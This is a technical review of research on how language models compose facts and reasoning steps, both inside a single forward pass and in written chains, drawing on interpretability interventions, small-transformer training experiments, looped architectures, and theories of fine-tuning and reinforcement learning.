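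In four-hop questions, the answer first became readable at the last word of the question at layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate result became readable at the subject of the question at layer 5.6. A vector at layer 4 can't depend on what the network produces at layer 5, so the early answer can't have come from the intermediate result, unless that result was already present in a form that Patchscopes couldn't read. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, at several positions in the text, and that attention in later layers selects among them. The wording of the question alone could make some answers more likely. For example, the word "currency" could make "dollar" more likely before the model has identified the country.

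On average, the answer appeared before the first intermediate result only in Llama 3's four-hop questions. In GPT-J's four-hop questions, the first intermediate result appeared at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5. Patchscopes also gives noisy results in early layers, where the text it produces may name a common country or city that happens to be the right answer. When the researchers discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the questions, the gap between the answer and the first intermediate result in Llama 3 shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2.

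To measure how much the early signal matters, they also ran each question a second time with noise added to its subject, then copied single activations from the noisy run into the clean one. In GPT-J, damaging the early layers at the last few words lowered the probability of the right answer more than damaging them at the subject, especially in longer chains. In Llama 3, damaging them at the subject lowered it more. So the model with the clearest inversion on average seems to depend rather little on its early answer.

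Intermediate results appear in a clearer order in arithmetic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Anthropic researchers read Claude Opus 4.5's internal state as it worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps. The value 21 ranked first about 70% of the way through the network, 42 slightly later, and 49 only in the final layers. Brauer and colleagues found a similar order when DeepSeek-V3 solved short systems of equations in a single pass, with earlier quantities appearing in earlier layers. This makes sense if models can use shortcuts only where training has provided them. A country and its capital often appear together in text, but few documents contain the answer to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7.

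### Changing the intermediate result

An intermediate result may be readable inside the network even though nothing later in the network uses it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models carry out multi-step reasoning, therefore calls causal interventions crucial for proving that such signals drive correct answers. In these interventions, the researcher replaces the intermediate result inside the network and checks the effect on the answer, as with a written step.

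Khandelwal and Pavlick did this by copying vectors between tasks that share f but differ in g. Suppose a model is asked for the Spanish antonym of "excessive", and they insert a vector from a run where it was asked for the German antonym of "bogus". If the vector encodes "authentic", the model should shift towards "auténtico", which isn't the right answer in either run. In the antonym tasks, the score of the original answer fell by 0.95 on average, while the score of the answer corresponding to "auténtico" rose by 0.20. The score of the German answer rose by 0.24, so the vector must also have encoded information about the German task or its answer.

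This is evidence that the model uses the antonym, but the intervention was much better at removing the old answer than at producing the new one. The effects were smaller for questions about products and companies, though they were larger in examples with a readable intermediate result than in those without. Copying vectors between the two arithmetic tasks mainly promoted the answer of the run that the vector came from, which could happen even if the vector contained no intermediate result.

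Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic had already traced a two-hop question in much more detail in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They trained a substitute for parts of the network, using 30 million features that each tend to respond to a recognisable concept. They then mapped which features influenced which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A shortcut that bypassed these two steps also contributed to the answer.

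The map describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, while suppressing the features for capitals left Texas largely unchanged. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that weren't American states had to be applied more strongly to change the answer. The researchers present the case as proof that this mechanism exists in one model, and say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

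*Verbalizable Representations* reports a larger test, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. The logit lens decodes a middle layer as if it encoded "spider" in the same way as the last layer, which often isn't true early in the network. The Jacobian lens instead estimates how a small change at each layer affects the model's later output, averages this over 1,000 texts, and uses the average to convert the layer's vector into words. The researchers found that the tuned lens, a related tool that learns to match the model's final predictions, tends to skip the intermediate result and show the answer. The choice of lens can therefore affect whether the model seems to compute an intermediate result.

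Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When they replaced the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left everything else in place, the model changed its answer from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer matching the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

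The swap might have worked only because the vector for "ant" already contained some of "6". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has the number. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that take images as well as text. Its 40 multi-hop questions asked for the capital of the country whose flag was in the picture. Changing the country alone could redirect the final answer, and changing the capital too gave more control over it.

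These results also bear on whether a model that seems to answer directly could be computing the intermediate result in a form that the lens can't read. The Anthropic researchers built a second representation of each intermediate concept without using their lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. The part that the lens could read accounted for only 10–15% of the variation in this representation, but swapping that part alone changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest worked on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers also stopped the readable part from changing in response. So the lens could read most of the useful information about the intermediate result in these questions. This makes hidden computation of the intermediate result less likely for similar questions in Claude, but doesn't rule it out for the film task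 in Llama 3, where Khandelwal and Pavlick used a different lens.

Other tasks in the same study show that a concept can be readable without the model using it. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and the lens showed the word "Spanish" both when the model continued the passage and when it answered a question about it. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A researcher who only had the lens readings couldn't have told which task used the concept.

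A lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right column, although the lens showed almost no numbers. The model must have had some information about line length. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, the lens did show numbers, and changing them changed the reply. An intermediate result that a lens can't find may therefore still be present in another form, as Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge about their own method.

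Brauer and colleagues put dots or counting sequences between the question and the answer, which gave the model extra positions to work with but no meaningful text in them. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%, whereas the older model in Wei and colleagues' test had gained nothing from a row of dots. Some questions asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When the model got these wrong, the logit lens still showed both numbers but not their sum.

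They then copied the stored activations for the dots from one system of equations into another with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. The answer that fitted the new value rose from about 236th place to 15th in the model's ranking. The model's actual answer changed in 35% of cases but became the expected one in only 6%, so most of the changes were errors. An intervention can show that some activations matter without giving researchers full control over the value they carry.

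A successful swap shows that the later layers will use a different intermediate result if they receive one. It doesn't show how the model got its original answer, because a shortcut may also have contributed, as in the Dallas question. A failed swap is even harder to interpret, because the model may have taken the direct route, it may not know the fact that the new answer requires, or the researchers may have changed only part of the representation. To establish that a route is direct, researchers would have to remove the intermediate result in every form and find that the model still answered correctly, but no existing lens is guaranteed to find every form.

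## What training makes internal composition possible

A model can store both facts in the book question and still fail to combine them in one forward pass, possibly because of where it stores them. If Boyne's birth year is only in the early layers, the model can retrieve it when his name is in the question. But when the question gives only the book's title, the model may not identify Boyne until the middle layers, after the layers that hold his birth year have already run. If this explanation is right, the model should be able to retrieve such a fact in the first hop but not in the second, and running the same layers again should help.

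Alternatively, a model may only be able to combine facts that appeared in the same training document, so it would fail on facts from two separate documents. Or the model may have learned a shortcut from the title to 1971 because many web pages give both. It would then do well on the books those pages cover and badly on others. Its score should drop when researchers remove the covered books from the test.

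These predictions are hard to check on commercial models because developers don't disclose the training data. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers that researchers train from scratch on invented facts.

### From memorising to composing

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on 40,000 invented facts, each linking one of 2,000 invented entities to another. The training data included every fact on its own, along with 273,600 two-hop examples. Those examples were all built from the same 95% of the facts, called the combined facts here. The other 5%, the isolated facts, never appeared in a two-hop example during training.

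The eight-layer model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but up to that point it got at most 9.2% of new pairs of combined facts right. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it got almost all of them right. This delayed change from memorising to generalising is called grokking. On pairs of isolated facts, the model still scored zero after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues explain grokking by how much the model has to store. Memorising everything means storing 313,600 items, the single facts plus the two-hop examples, whereas composing needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution that stores less. With more two-hop examples per fact, the gap in storage widens, and the model also learned faster. With 18 examples per fact, it reached 96.7% on new pairs before it had finished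 fitting the training data. Adding more entities while keeping this ratio fixed did not change the speed of learning.

Composition requires the model to store a fact twice because the two hops happen in different layers. The lower layers find the intermediate result, and the upper layers need their own copy of a fact to use it in the second hop. Training never required an isolated fact in the second hop, so it didn't teach the upper layers to store it. The same kind of model did generalise to isolated facts when the task was to compare two entities, for example by age. This fits the explanation, since a model can look up two ages side by side in the same layers.

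The logit lens showed the intermediate result at layer 5 throughout grokking, but at first, changing the activations there had very little effect on the answer. The model was therefore probably recalling a memorised answer directly from the question. The effect grew as the upper layers learned the second hop.

These requirements reduce how much training data a transformer saves by sharing an intermediate result. A transformer may need to store many facts twice, and Wang and colleagues' model used them only after very long training with about seven worked combinations per fact.

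### The role a fact plays in training

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested questions that mixed both kinds of fact. After long training, their model could answer when the isolated fact came first and the combined one second, but never when the order was reversed. They then removed some facts from the second hop of every training question but kept using them elsewhere. The model failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second hop, but did as well as before on the others, including those that used the same facts in the first hop.

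This supports the storage explanation and counts against the idea that each pair has to appear in training, because the model could answer pairs it had never seen if the second fact had been the second hop of some other question. Finding the intermediate result wasn't the obstacle, since Ye and colleagues could decode it in 92% of cases for combined facts while the model was still memorising. As training continued, the vectors for the same entity became more alike across questions, which would let later layers treat them the same way.

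In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry and studied what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the model answers a one-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into a word. A linear formula predicted the last layer's vector from layer 5's almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. So training on isolated facts had taught the upper layers to convert them into output, but had never required those layers to look them up. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers further, giving them isolated facts as vectors instead of words. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, although the extra training included no two-hop examples.

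In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) used sentences instead of symbols. They generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with attributes such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. For one group, the training text also combined facts, for instance by giving the birthday of a person's friend. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model on all this text, fine-tuned it on questions about three quarters of that group, and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the people who had appeared only in plain biographies.

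Without any combined text, the model got about 97% of single facts about the plain-biography group right, but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of adding to the training text. The best raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for the exposed group, but none raised it above 2% for the others. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone.

The 76% may come more from shortcuts than from composition. Combined texts that named the friend had no effect on their own. Training on texts that left out the name gave 54% with ordinary sentences and 71% with structured data. These texts have the same form as a two-hop question followed by its answer, so a model could learn from them to link a person directly to a friend's birthday. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model probably learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable method of composing.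 Their design can't show which hop failed for the plain-biography group, because those people's friends and enemies all belonged to that group too.

Karmim and colleagues say internal composition requires exposure to combined text. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, give evidence against this. They trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer on a smaller version of Wang and colleagues' task, with 200 entities. They showed the model every fact a second time, with a placeholder token that moved it into the position of the second hop in a longer question. The model eventually answered questions made entirely from facts it had never seen in a two-hop example.

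The change worked only under certain conditions. When Venuto and Venuto gave the new format to isolated facts but not to combined ones, the model failed on questions made from isolated facts. When they removed all the two-hop examples, it failed on questions made from either kind of fact. When they gave the new format to only some of the isolated facts, the model partly succeeded, but it had no success in a full-size version of the task. They suggest that the shared format links isolated facts to a way of composing that the model learned from the combined ones.

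Venuto and Venuto held back single facts about entities that appeared in many other two-hop examples, while Karmim and colleagues held back whole people, so the two studies aren't direct opposites. It is also unclear how to use the method on ordinary text, where the second hop has no fixed position. A model can also answer a new combination correctly without composing the facts. According to Venuto and Venuto, Lin and colleagues attribute the success of their related method on simple datasets to a direct shortcut from the subject to the answer.

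### Longer chains

The training needed rises steeply with the number of hops. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on invented facts about 500 people, using 20 relations such as "teacher" and "instructor". They counted a task as learned once accuracy passed 80%.

| Hops | Possible sequences of relations | Training questions when the model learned the task | Share of all possible questions |
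|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 160,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Yao and colleagues tested only a few training set sizes, so the real thresholds may be lower. For three hops, accuracy was 5% with 100,000 training questions and 95% with 200,000. With half as many people and relations, the required training data increased less, to 5 times the two-hop amount for three hops and 20 times for four. In both cases, the models correctly answered questions they hadn't seen, so they weren't just memorising.

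Longer chains seem to need more training data mostly because they have more possible sequences. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples. Training on shorter chains before longer ones also reduced the data needed, though the amount still grew with each hop. The models looked up intermediate results one at a time in successive layers, and Yao and colleagues give a proof suggesting that a transformer must have more layers to handle longer chains.

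### Running the same layers again

If the missing second copy is the problem, a network that uses the same layers for both hops shouldn't need one. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this with looped transformers (also called recurrent-depth transformers). They trained a four-layer block on a dataset the same size as Wang and colleagues' and tested it on pairs of isolated facts.

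With one pass through the shared block, the model never learned the task. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes, also failed, even though the logit lens could recover the intermediate result. With two passes, the model learned the task after about 7,000 rounds of training. With four, it needed only about 2,000 rounds and less total time.

Zhang and colleagues tried a similar design, with two passes through four layers. They tested it on invented facts and on sentences based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. The table gives the results for their GPT-style models.

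| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model, invented facts | Looped model, invented facts | Looped model, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Combined | Improves late in training | 97% | 98% |
| Combined | Isolated | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

Sharing layers forces the network to represent an intermediate result in much the same way as a word in the input. Zhang and colleagues compared an entity's vector when it was the intermediate result with its vector when the question named it. The cosine similarity between the two, where 1 means the same direction, was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped model. The layers that had learned to look up facts about a named entity could therefore do the same for one that the network had just found.

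Looping also helps with longer chains. Kohli and colleagues trained models on gradually longer questions about 200 entities. The model that made eight passes in training learned chains of up to 16 hops, and with extra passes at test time, it could handle 24. More passes in training helped even when every model stopped training at 12 hops. The model trained with six passes then reached 14 hops, and the one trained with eight reached 19.

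A model trained with a varying number of passes took more than 1.3 million steps to learn chains of up to four hops, then fewer than about 8,000 steps for each additional hop. Each length had the same pool of 15,000 questions. This contrasts with Yao and colleagues' hundredfold increase, but the two studies used different networks of facts and different training schedules, so looping may not account for all the difference.

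Extra passes eventually do harm, a problem known as overthinking. The right answer's lead over its nearest competitor grew with each pass, peaked, and then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains, which limited how long a chain the model could handle. Kohli and colleagues therefore stopped the loop once the prediction had settled and the model was confident in it, so easy questions used fewer passes. With looping, the network doesn't have to store each fact twice, but each extra pass adds computation. These tests of longer chains used only combined facts.

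### Larger models and tests without shortcuts

Storage can't be the whole explanation, because models can also fail when both facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. Some were transformers and others were linear models, which compress the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. Each test prompt contained three people's birth years, followed by statements that three others each shared a birth year with one of the first three. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. The names and years were random, so a model couldn't have memorised the answer, but it could score 33.3% by guessing among the three years.

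Every model stayed within 5 points of 33.3% except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50%. Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text among the statements. The models could find single facts, since all of them scored at least 99% when the prompt stated the person's birth year directly and had no extra text. Changing the wording or asking about cities instead of years didn't help.

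Allen-Zhu treats these results as a failure of learning and recommends including simple reasoning examples early in pretraining. He tested only base models, without instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and his training runs were far smaller than those for current commercial models.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested models including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o on fictional facts, so the models could not have remembered the answers from pretraining. The models could combine two facts without writing out their reasoning when both were in the prompt or had appeared together in fine-tuning. When the facts came from separate documents, the models scored no better than chance, even though *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), a later version of the paper, reports "perfect recall of the individual facts". They could answer these questions with a chain of thought.

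This is the best evidence that facts need to appear together, but it has other possible explanations. If one document contains both facts, a model can learn to link the first entity directly to the answer. Facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning may also be harder to combine than facts that appeared in many contexts during pretraining. The failure to combine separately learned facts is also consistent with the storage explanation, since nothing in the fine-tuning required the model to use the second fact as a second hop.

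Testing models on real facts avoids the problems of fine-tuning but makes shortcuts harder to exclude. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* introduces SOCRATES, a dataset that leaves out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. It also removes cases where a model could guess the answer or get it from a partial match. The best models composed 80% of the facts correctly when the intermediate result was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the gap between countries and years is more informative than the scores themselves.

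The gap suggests that shortcuts don't explain all the successes, and it fits what the small models do. People often write about the capital or currency of a country they have described indirectly, so training text contains many examples in which a fact about a country is the second hop. Texts rarely identify a year indirectly and then ask what else happened in it. This explanation is an inference from the pattern, because researchers can't count such examples in undisclosed training data. For the same reason, they can't be certain that they have removed every question with a possible shortcut.

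The swaps inside Claude, and DeepSeek-V3's direct answers to systems of equations, suggest that larger models can compose in one forward pass, so the near-chance scores of Allen-Zhu's models don't reflect a general limit of transformers. This evidence doesn't refute the experiments on isolated facts, though, because spiders and their legs, for instance, appear together in many texts. A stronger test would be to teach a large model new facts, each in its own document, and then ask for combinations in which the second fact had never been used as a second hop.

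## How models learn to recombine written reasoning steps

A model that writes "John Boyne" before looking up his birth year doesn't need a second copy of that fact in its later layers, but it still has to learn which results to write and how to use each one in the next step. Developers mainly teach this through supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce worked examples, and reinforcement learning, where it tries problems itself and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The reward often depends only on the final answer, so the model gets no direct information about which steps were good.

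### Training on intermediate results

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that training on intermediate results can make an otherwise infeasible problem learnable in polynomial time. Its main example is parity. The input is a string of d bits, and a fixed rule selects half of the positions. The model has to predict whether the selected positions contain an odd or even number of 1s, without being given the positions.

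Parity is hard to learn because a rule that is almost right does no better than guessing. Suppose the string has eight bits and the rule selects positions 1, 4, 5 and 7. A model that uses positions 1, 4 and 5 but leaves out 7 is right only when bit 7 is 0, which is half the time. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A partial solution to parity doesn't reduce the error, so there is almost nothing to show which adjustments lead towards the right rule. If the string has 32 bits and the rule selects 16 of them, there are about 601 million possible rules.

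Now suppose each training example also gives the parity of positions 1 and 4, then the parity of positions 5 and 7, before the answer. To predict the first parity, the model only has to find the right pair of positions among the 496 pairs in a 32-bit string. To get the answer, it combines the two parities it has already written. Longer strings work the same way, with a tree of results that each combine two earlier values. If the rule selects 16 positions, the tree has 15 results, including the answer.

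The proof uses a measure of complexity that grows polynomially with the length of the sequence but exponentially with the number of values each output depends on. Each output depends on two values when the examples include intermediate results, however long the string is, whereas the answer depends on d/2 values when they are left out. The number of training examples in the theorem grows roughly with the square of this measure, so it stays polynomial in d when intermediate results are included. Earlier work had shown that without intermediate results, a network trained by gradient descent performs close to chance unless training takes exponentially many updates.

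During training, the model reads correct intermediate results, but when it answers a new question, it has to read its own. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. If each of the 15 steps is wrong 0.1% of the time, the answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

The theorem applies to a simple recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one token at a time. Wies and colleagues also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, an early language model. The transformer easily learned 32-bit parity with intermediate results, but without them it had learned nothing after more than 2 million training steps. They also cite an experiment on eight-digit addition, in which writing out the calculations raised a model's accuracy from about 35% to over 99%.

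The proof extends to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, with the output of each logic gate in a circuit as an intermediate result. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time method can learn some of these functions from final answers alone. Parity can be learned this way, because a program that knows the rule is a parity can treat each example as a linear equation and solve for the selected positions. The parity result is therefore about how neural networks learn, though networks with specially chosen starting weights can learn parities efficiently.

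Training with intermediate results takes exponentially fewer examples, but somebody has to supply those results. To label the parity of positions 1 and 4, a person must already know that the rule uses them, and the 15 labels together almost reveal the rule. For an arbitrary function, the labels would have to cover every gate in the circuit. Much of the work therefore moves from training the model to decomposing the task, as it did when researchers chose 14 examples to cover the SCAN command language. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number of labels could give a similar advantage.

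### Rewards for the final answer

Rewarding a language model for its final answer doesn't require labels for the steps. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) studied when such rewards are enough for a model to learn to combine steps. In their theory, a chain of thought has S steps, and at each step the model chooses one of several operations that it can already perform. A verifier checks only the final output. Training changes how often the model chooses each operation, but not the operations themselves.

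The result depends on the task-advantage ratio. For a given operation at a given step, this is

ρ = P(success if the model chooses the operation) / P(success if it doesn't).

Suppose a model can start on the book question by naming the author or the publisher. If 60% of the attempts that name the author end with the right year, against 20% of the others, the ratio for naming the author is 3. On average, training on successful attempts changes the operation's score in proportion to

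P(chosen | success) × (1 − P(chosen)) × (1 − 1/ρ).

The last factor determines whether training makes an operation more or less likely. It is 2/3 when the ratio is 3, zero when the ratio is 1, and negative when the ratio is below 1, so training favours operations that make success more likely. Because of the other factors, training has no effect on an operation that the model never chooses.

Barzilai and colleagues prove that training finds the right chain if, at every step, the right operation has a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some positive α, and every wrong operation has a ratio below 1. Apart from a logarithmic factor, their bound on the number of updates grows with the square of the chain's length, so doubling the length makes the bound about four times as large. The bound is also about 100 times as large if the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) has a 0.1% probability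 of choosing one of the right operations instead of 1%.

The size of α depends on whether partly correct chains are useful. Suppose each wrong step multiplies the chance of success by λ. Then α is at least (1 − λ)/λ, which is 1 when λ is 50%, and this bound doesn't shrink as the chain gets longer. In parity, by contrast, the model goes through the string and decides whether to include each bit, and a single mistake reduces it to guessing. Getting one bit right therefore helps only if every other decision is right. For a model that starts by deciding at random, α is 1/2^(d−1), or less than one in two billion for 32 bits. Barzilai and colleagues think real reasoning problems rarely behave like parity, because wrong steps usually make a right answer less likely.

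The S² bound counts updates but not failed attempts, since it assumes that the model keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. Consider a chain of 20 steps where the model chooses correctly half the time and λ is 50%. On average, each step multiplies the chance of success by 0.75, so only about 0.3% of attempts succeed at first. With 40 steps, about 0.001% do. A long chain can therefore be impractical to learn this way, even though every success moves the model in the right direction.

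Rewarding the final answer can also reinforce the wrong chain, and the same reward can teach two base models different chains. In one example, the prompt is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two digits. Writing 1, 1 always succeeds, writing 2, 2 succeeds only when the prompt is 1, and mixed digits always fail. If the model initially writes 1 with probability 25% at each step, a first digit of 1 leads to success 25% of the time, while a first digit of 2 leads to success 37.5% of the time. Training therefore pushes the model towards 2, 2, and it ends up with 50% accuracy. If the initial probability of writing 1 is above one third, training pushes the model towards 1, 1, and it ends up with 100% accuracy.

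### From familiar fragments to new compositions

In 2023, Dziri and colleagues argued in *Faith and Fate* that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching them to fragments of computations from their training data, without necessarily learning reusable operations. They based this on tests of multiplication, logic puzzles and a dynamic programming problem. The models they tested are long out of date, but their claim is still a useful hypothesis. If a model only matches fragments, it should do badly when a problem combines familiar operations in a new way.

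Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested new combinations of invented functions that change strings, for instance by reversing them. The functions have meaningless names such as func_16. The model first learned each function from its definition. The researchers then hid the definitions and asked for the output of nested calls such as func_2(func_16(x), 3) for a given string x.

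Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but didn't teach it to compose them. When the training included problems with two nested functions, the model also learned to solve problems with more functions than it had practised. Fine-tuning on composed problems, using the model's own correct solutions, didn't have this effect. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target (for example, 95 + 18 − 14 = 99). The model needed to know the game's basic operations, but it didn't have to practise composing them.

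These results bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. Critics point out that a trained model's advantage over the original often shrinks when both models get many attempts at each problem, which suggests that the original could already find the answers. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), a blog summary with the same title as the study, reports that the advantage shrank on problems with one function and, to a lesser extent, two, but remained large on problems with three or more. Tests on easy problems can therefore miss what a model has learned about composing functions.

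### Skills and routing

Composing functions also requires sending the right results to each of them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from routing. A skill, which other papers call a sub-function, is a local operation such as adding two numbers or reversing a string. A routing mechanism determines the interface between skills by selecting which earlier results the next skill receives. For example, the third function in a chain might receive only the first function's output, or the first two outputs joined together.

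Kong and colleagues describe a written solution as the result of hidden choices about which skills and routing mechanisms to use. They prove that, under certain conditions, the solutions alone contain enough information to recover these choices, except for their names. One condition is that each module must appear in varied contexts. If a program only sorts a list just before taking its median, a learner could mistake the two steps for one routine. Examples that sort a list before searching it or removing duplicates show that sorting is a separate operation.

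Different choices must also leave different evidence in the text. When solving 2(x + 3) = 14, a student who divides first writes x + 3 = 7, while one who expands first writes 2x + 6 = 14, so the next line shows which they chose. Valid reasoning must also allow only some combinations of steps. When adding 58 and 67, a student who has found that 8 + 7 = 15 has to write 5 and carry 1. Other, more technical conditions exclude cases such as two modules that always have the same neighbours.

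A second theorem guarantees a consistent solution to a new problem if every local combination of choices the problem requires has appeared in training, even if the whole chain is new. This guarantee is closer to Dziri and colleagues' account than the talk of reusable modules suggests, since a model could satisfy it by fitting together small, familiar fragments. The two accounts differ mainly in how small the fragments are and how freely the model can combine them.

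Both theorems describe what a learner could infer if it knew the full distribution of solutions. They don't show that training a language model on a finite set of examples will find the modules.

The theory also explains why the two kinds of training might complement each other. If fine-tuning shows one standard solution to each problem, a model can reproduce it perfectly without separating the steps, and more copies of it won't help. Reinforcement learning lets the model try variations. Suppose a useful step appears in 20% of attempts, and attempts with it succeed 60% of the time, compared with 10% for the rest. The step then appears in 60% of the successful attempts, so training on those attempts makes the step more common. As in Barzilai and colleagues' theory, this works only if the model already takes the step sometimes and the step improves its chances of success.

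### Compound examples and missing modules

Kong and colleagues tested these ideas on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 24 string functions from Yuan and colleagues and 10 routing mechanisms of their own. They fine-tuned the model on solutions that ended in the right answer. During reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at each problem, and an attempt earned a reward only if its final string was exactly right. The prompts contained the functions' names but not their definitions.

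In the first experiment, both stages used only problems with three functions. Adding reinforcement learning still raised accuracy on single functions by 43.7%, so the model had learned something about each function separately. It raised accuracy by an average of 40.3% on new combinations, and by much less on combinations the model had already practised.

The researchers then compared practice on single functions with practice on compound problems. For each, they gave the same fine-tuned model 300 steps of reinforcement learning, then tested it on new problems with four functions. Accuracy was 4.8% before this training, 14.8% after practice on single functions, and 42.6% after practice on three-function problems. This is strong evidence that compound examples work better per training step. However, each three-function problem gives practice on three functions instead of one, so some of the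 advantage may come from the extra practice.

Another experiment tested this more directly by withholding eight of the 24 functions from reinforcement learning, although the model had been trained on them in fine-tuning. Accuracy fell on problems that used those functions. Adding the functions back to reinforcement learning in isolation helped somewhat, but the improvement didn't extend well to longer chains. Adding back compound problems that contained them restored much of the lost accuracy. Adding the isolated functions to the fine-tuning data instead made almost no difference.

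Routing followed the same pattern. When the researchers removed one routing mechanism from reinforcement learning, the model did worse on new problems that needed it. Adding back compound problems that used the mechanism recovered most of the lost performance. Shorter problems worked better than longer ones, perhaps because the routing is easier to distinguish when less else is happening.

These results resemble those of the experiments on isolated facts, where a model couldn't use a fact in the second hop unless the fact had appeared there during training. The explanation must be at least partly different, though, because a model that writes each string before applying the next function doesn't need a second copy of the function in later layers. It may instead have to learn to keep track of unfinished steps, or to apply a function to a string it wrote itself. Kong and colleagues' experiments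 don't distinguish between these possibilities.

### How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning divide the work

Kong and colleagues recommend introducing every skill in compound examples during fine-tuning, then practising new combinations with reinforcement learning. To test whether fine-tuning needs to cover every skill, they left four functions out of the fine-tuning data but included all 24 in reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on new combinations.

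| Functions in the fine-tuning data | Functions in each test problem | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 2 | 30% | 67% |
| All 24 | 3 | 22% | 55% |
| Four missing | 2 | 24% | 52% |
| Four missing | 3 | 15% | 36% |

Reinforcement learning helped in every case, but it didn't make up for the missing functions. Both versions of the model scored at least 96% on combinations from the training data, so testing only those combinations would have hidden most of the difference between the versions.

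For the second part, the researchers varied how much the combinations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning overlapped. The model did best on new problems when the two stages shared no combinations, and worst when fine-tuning had already covered every combination used in reinforcement learning. Kong and colleagues attribute this to exploration. Separate sets can also expose the model to more combinations in total, which could explain part of the benefit.

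There is less agreement about whether fine-tuning has to include compositions. Yuan and colleagues taught single functions first, then used reinforcement learning to teach composition. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a different result for chains of algebra problems over a finite field, where each answer feeds into the next problem. Reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's accuracy on chains of three to five parts when the fine-tuning data included two-part chains, but not when the data had no chains, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

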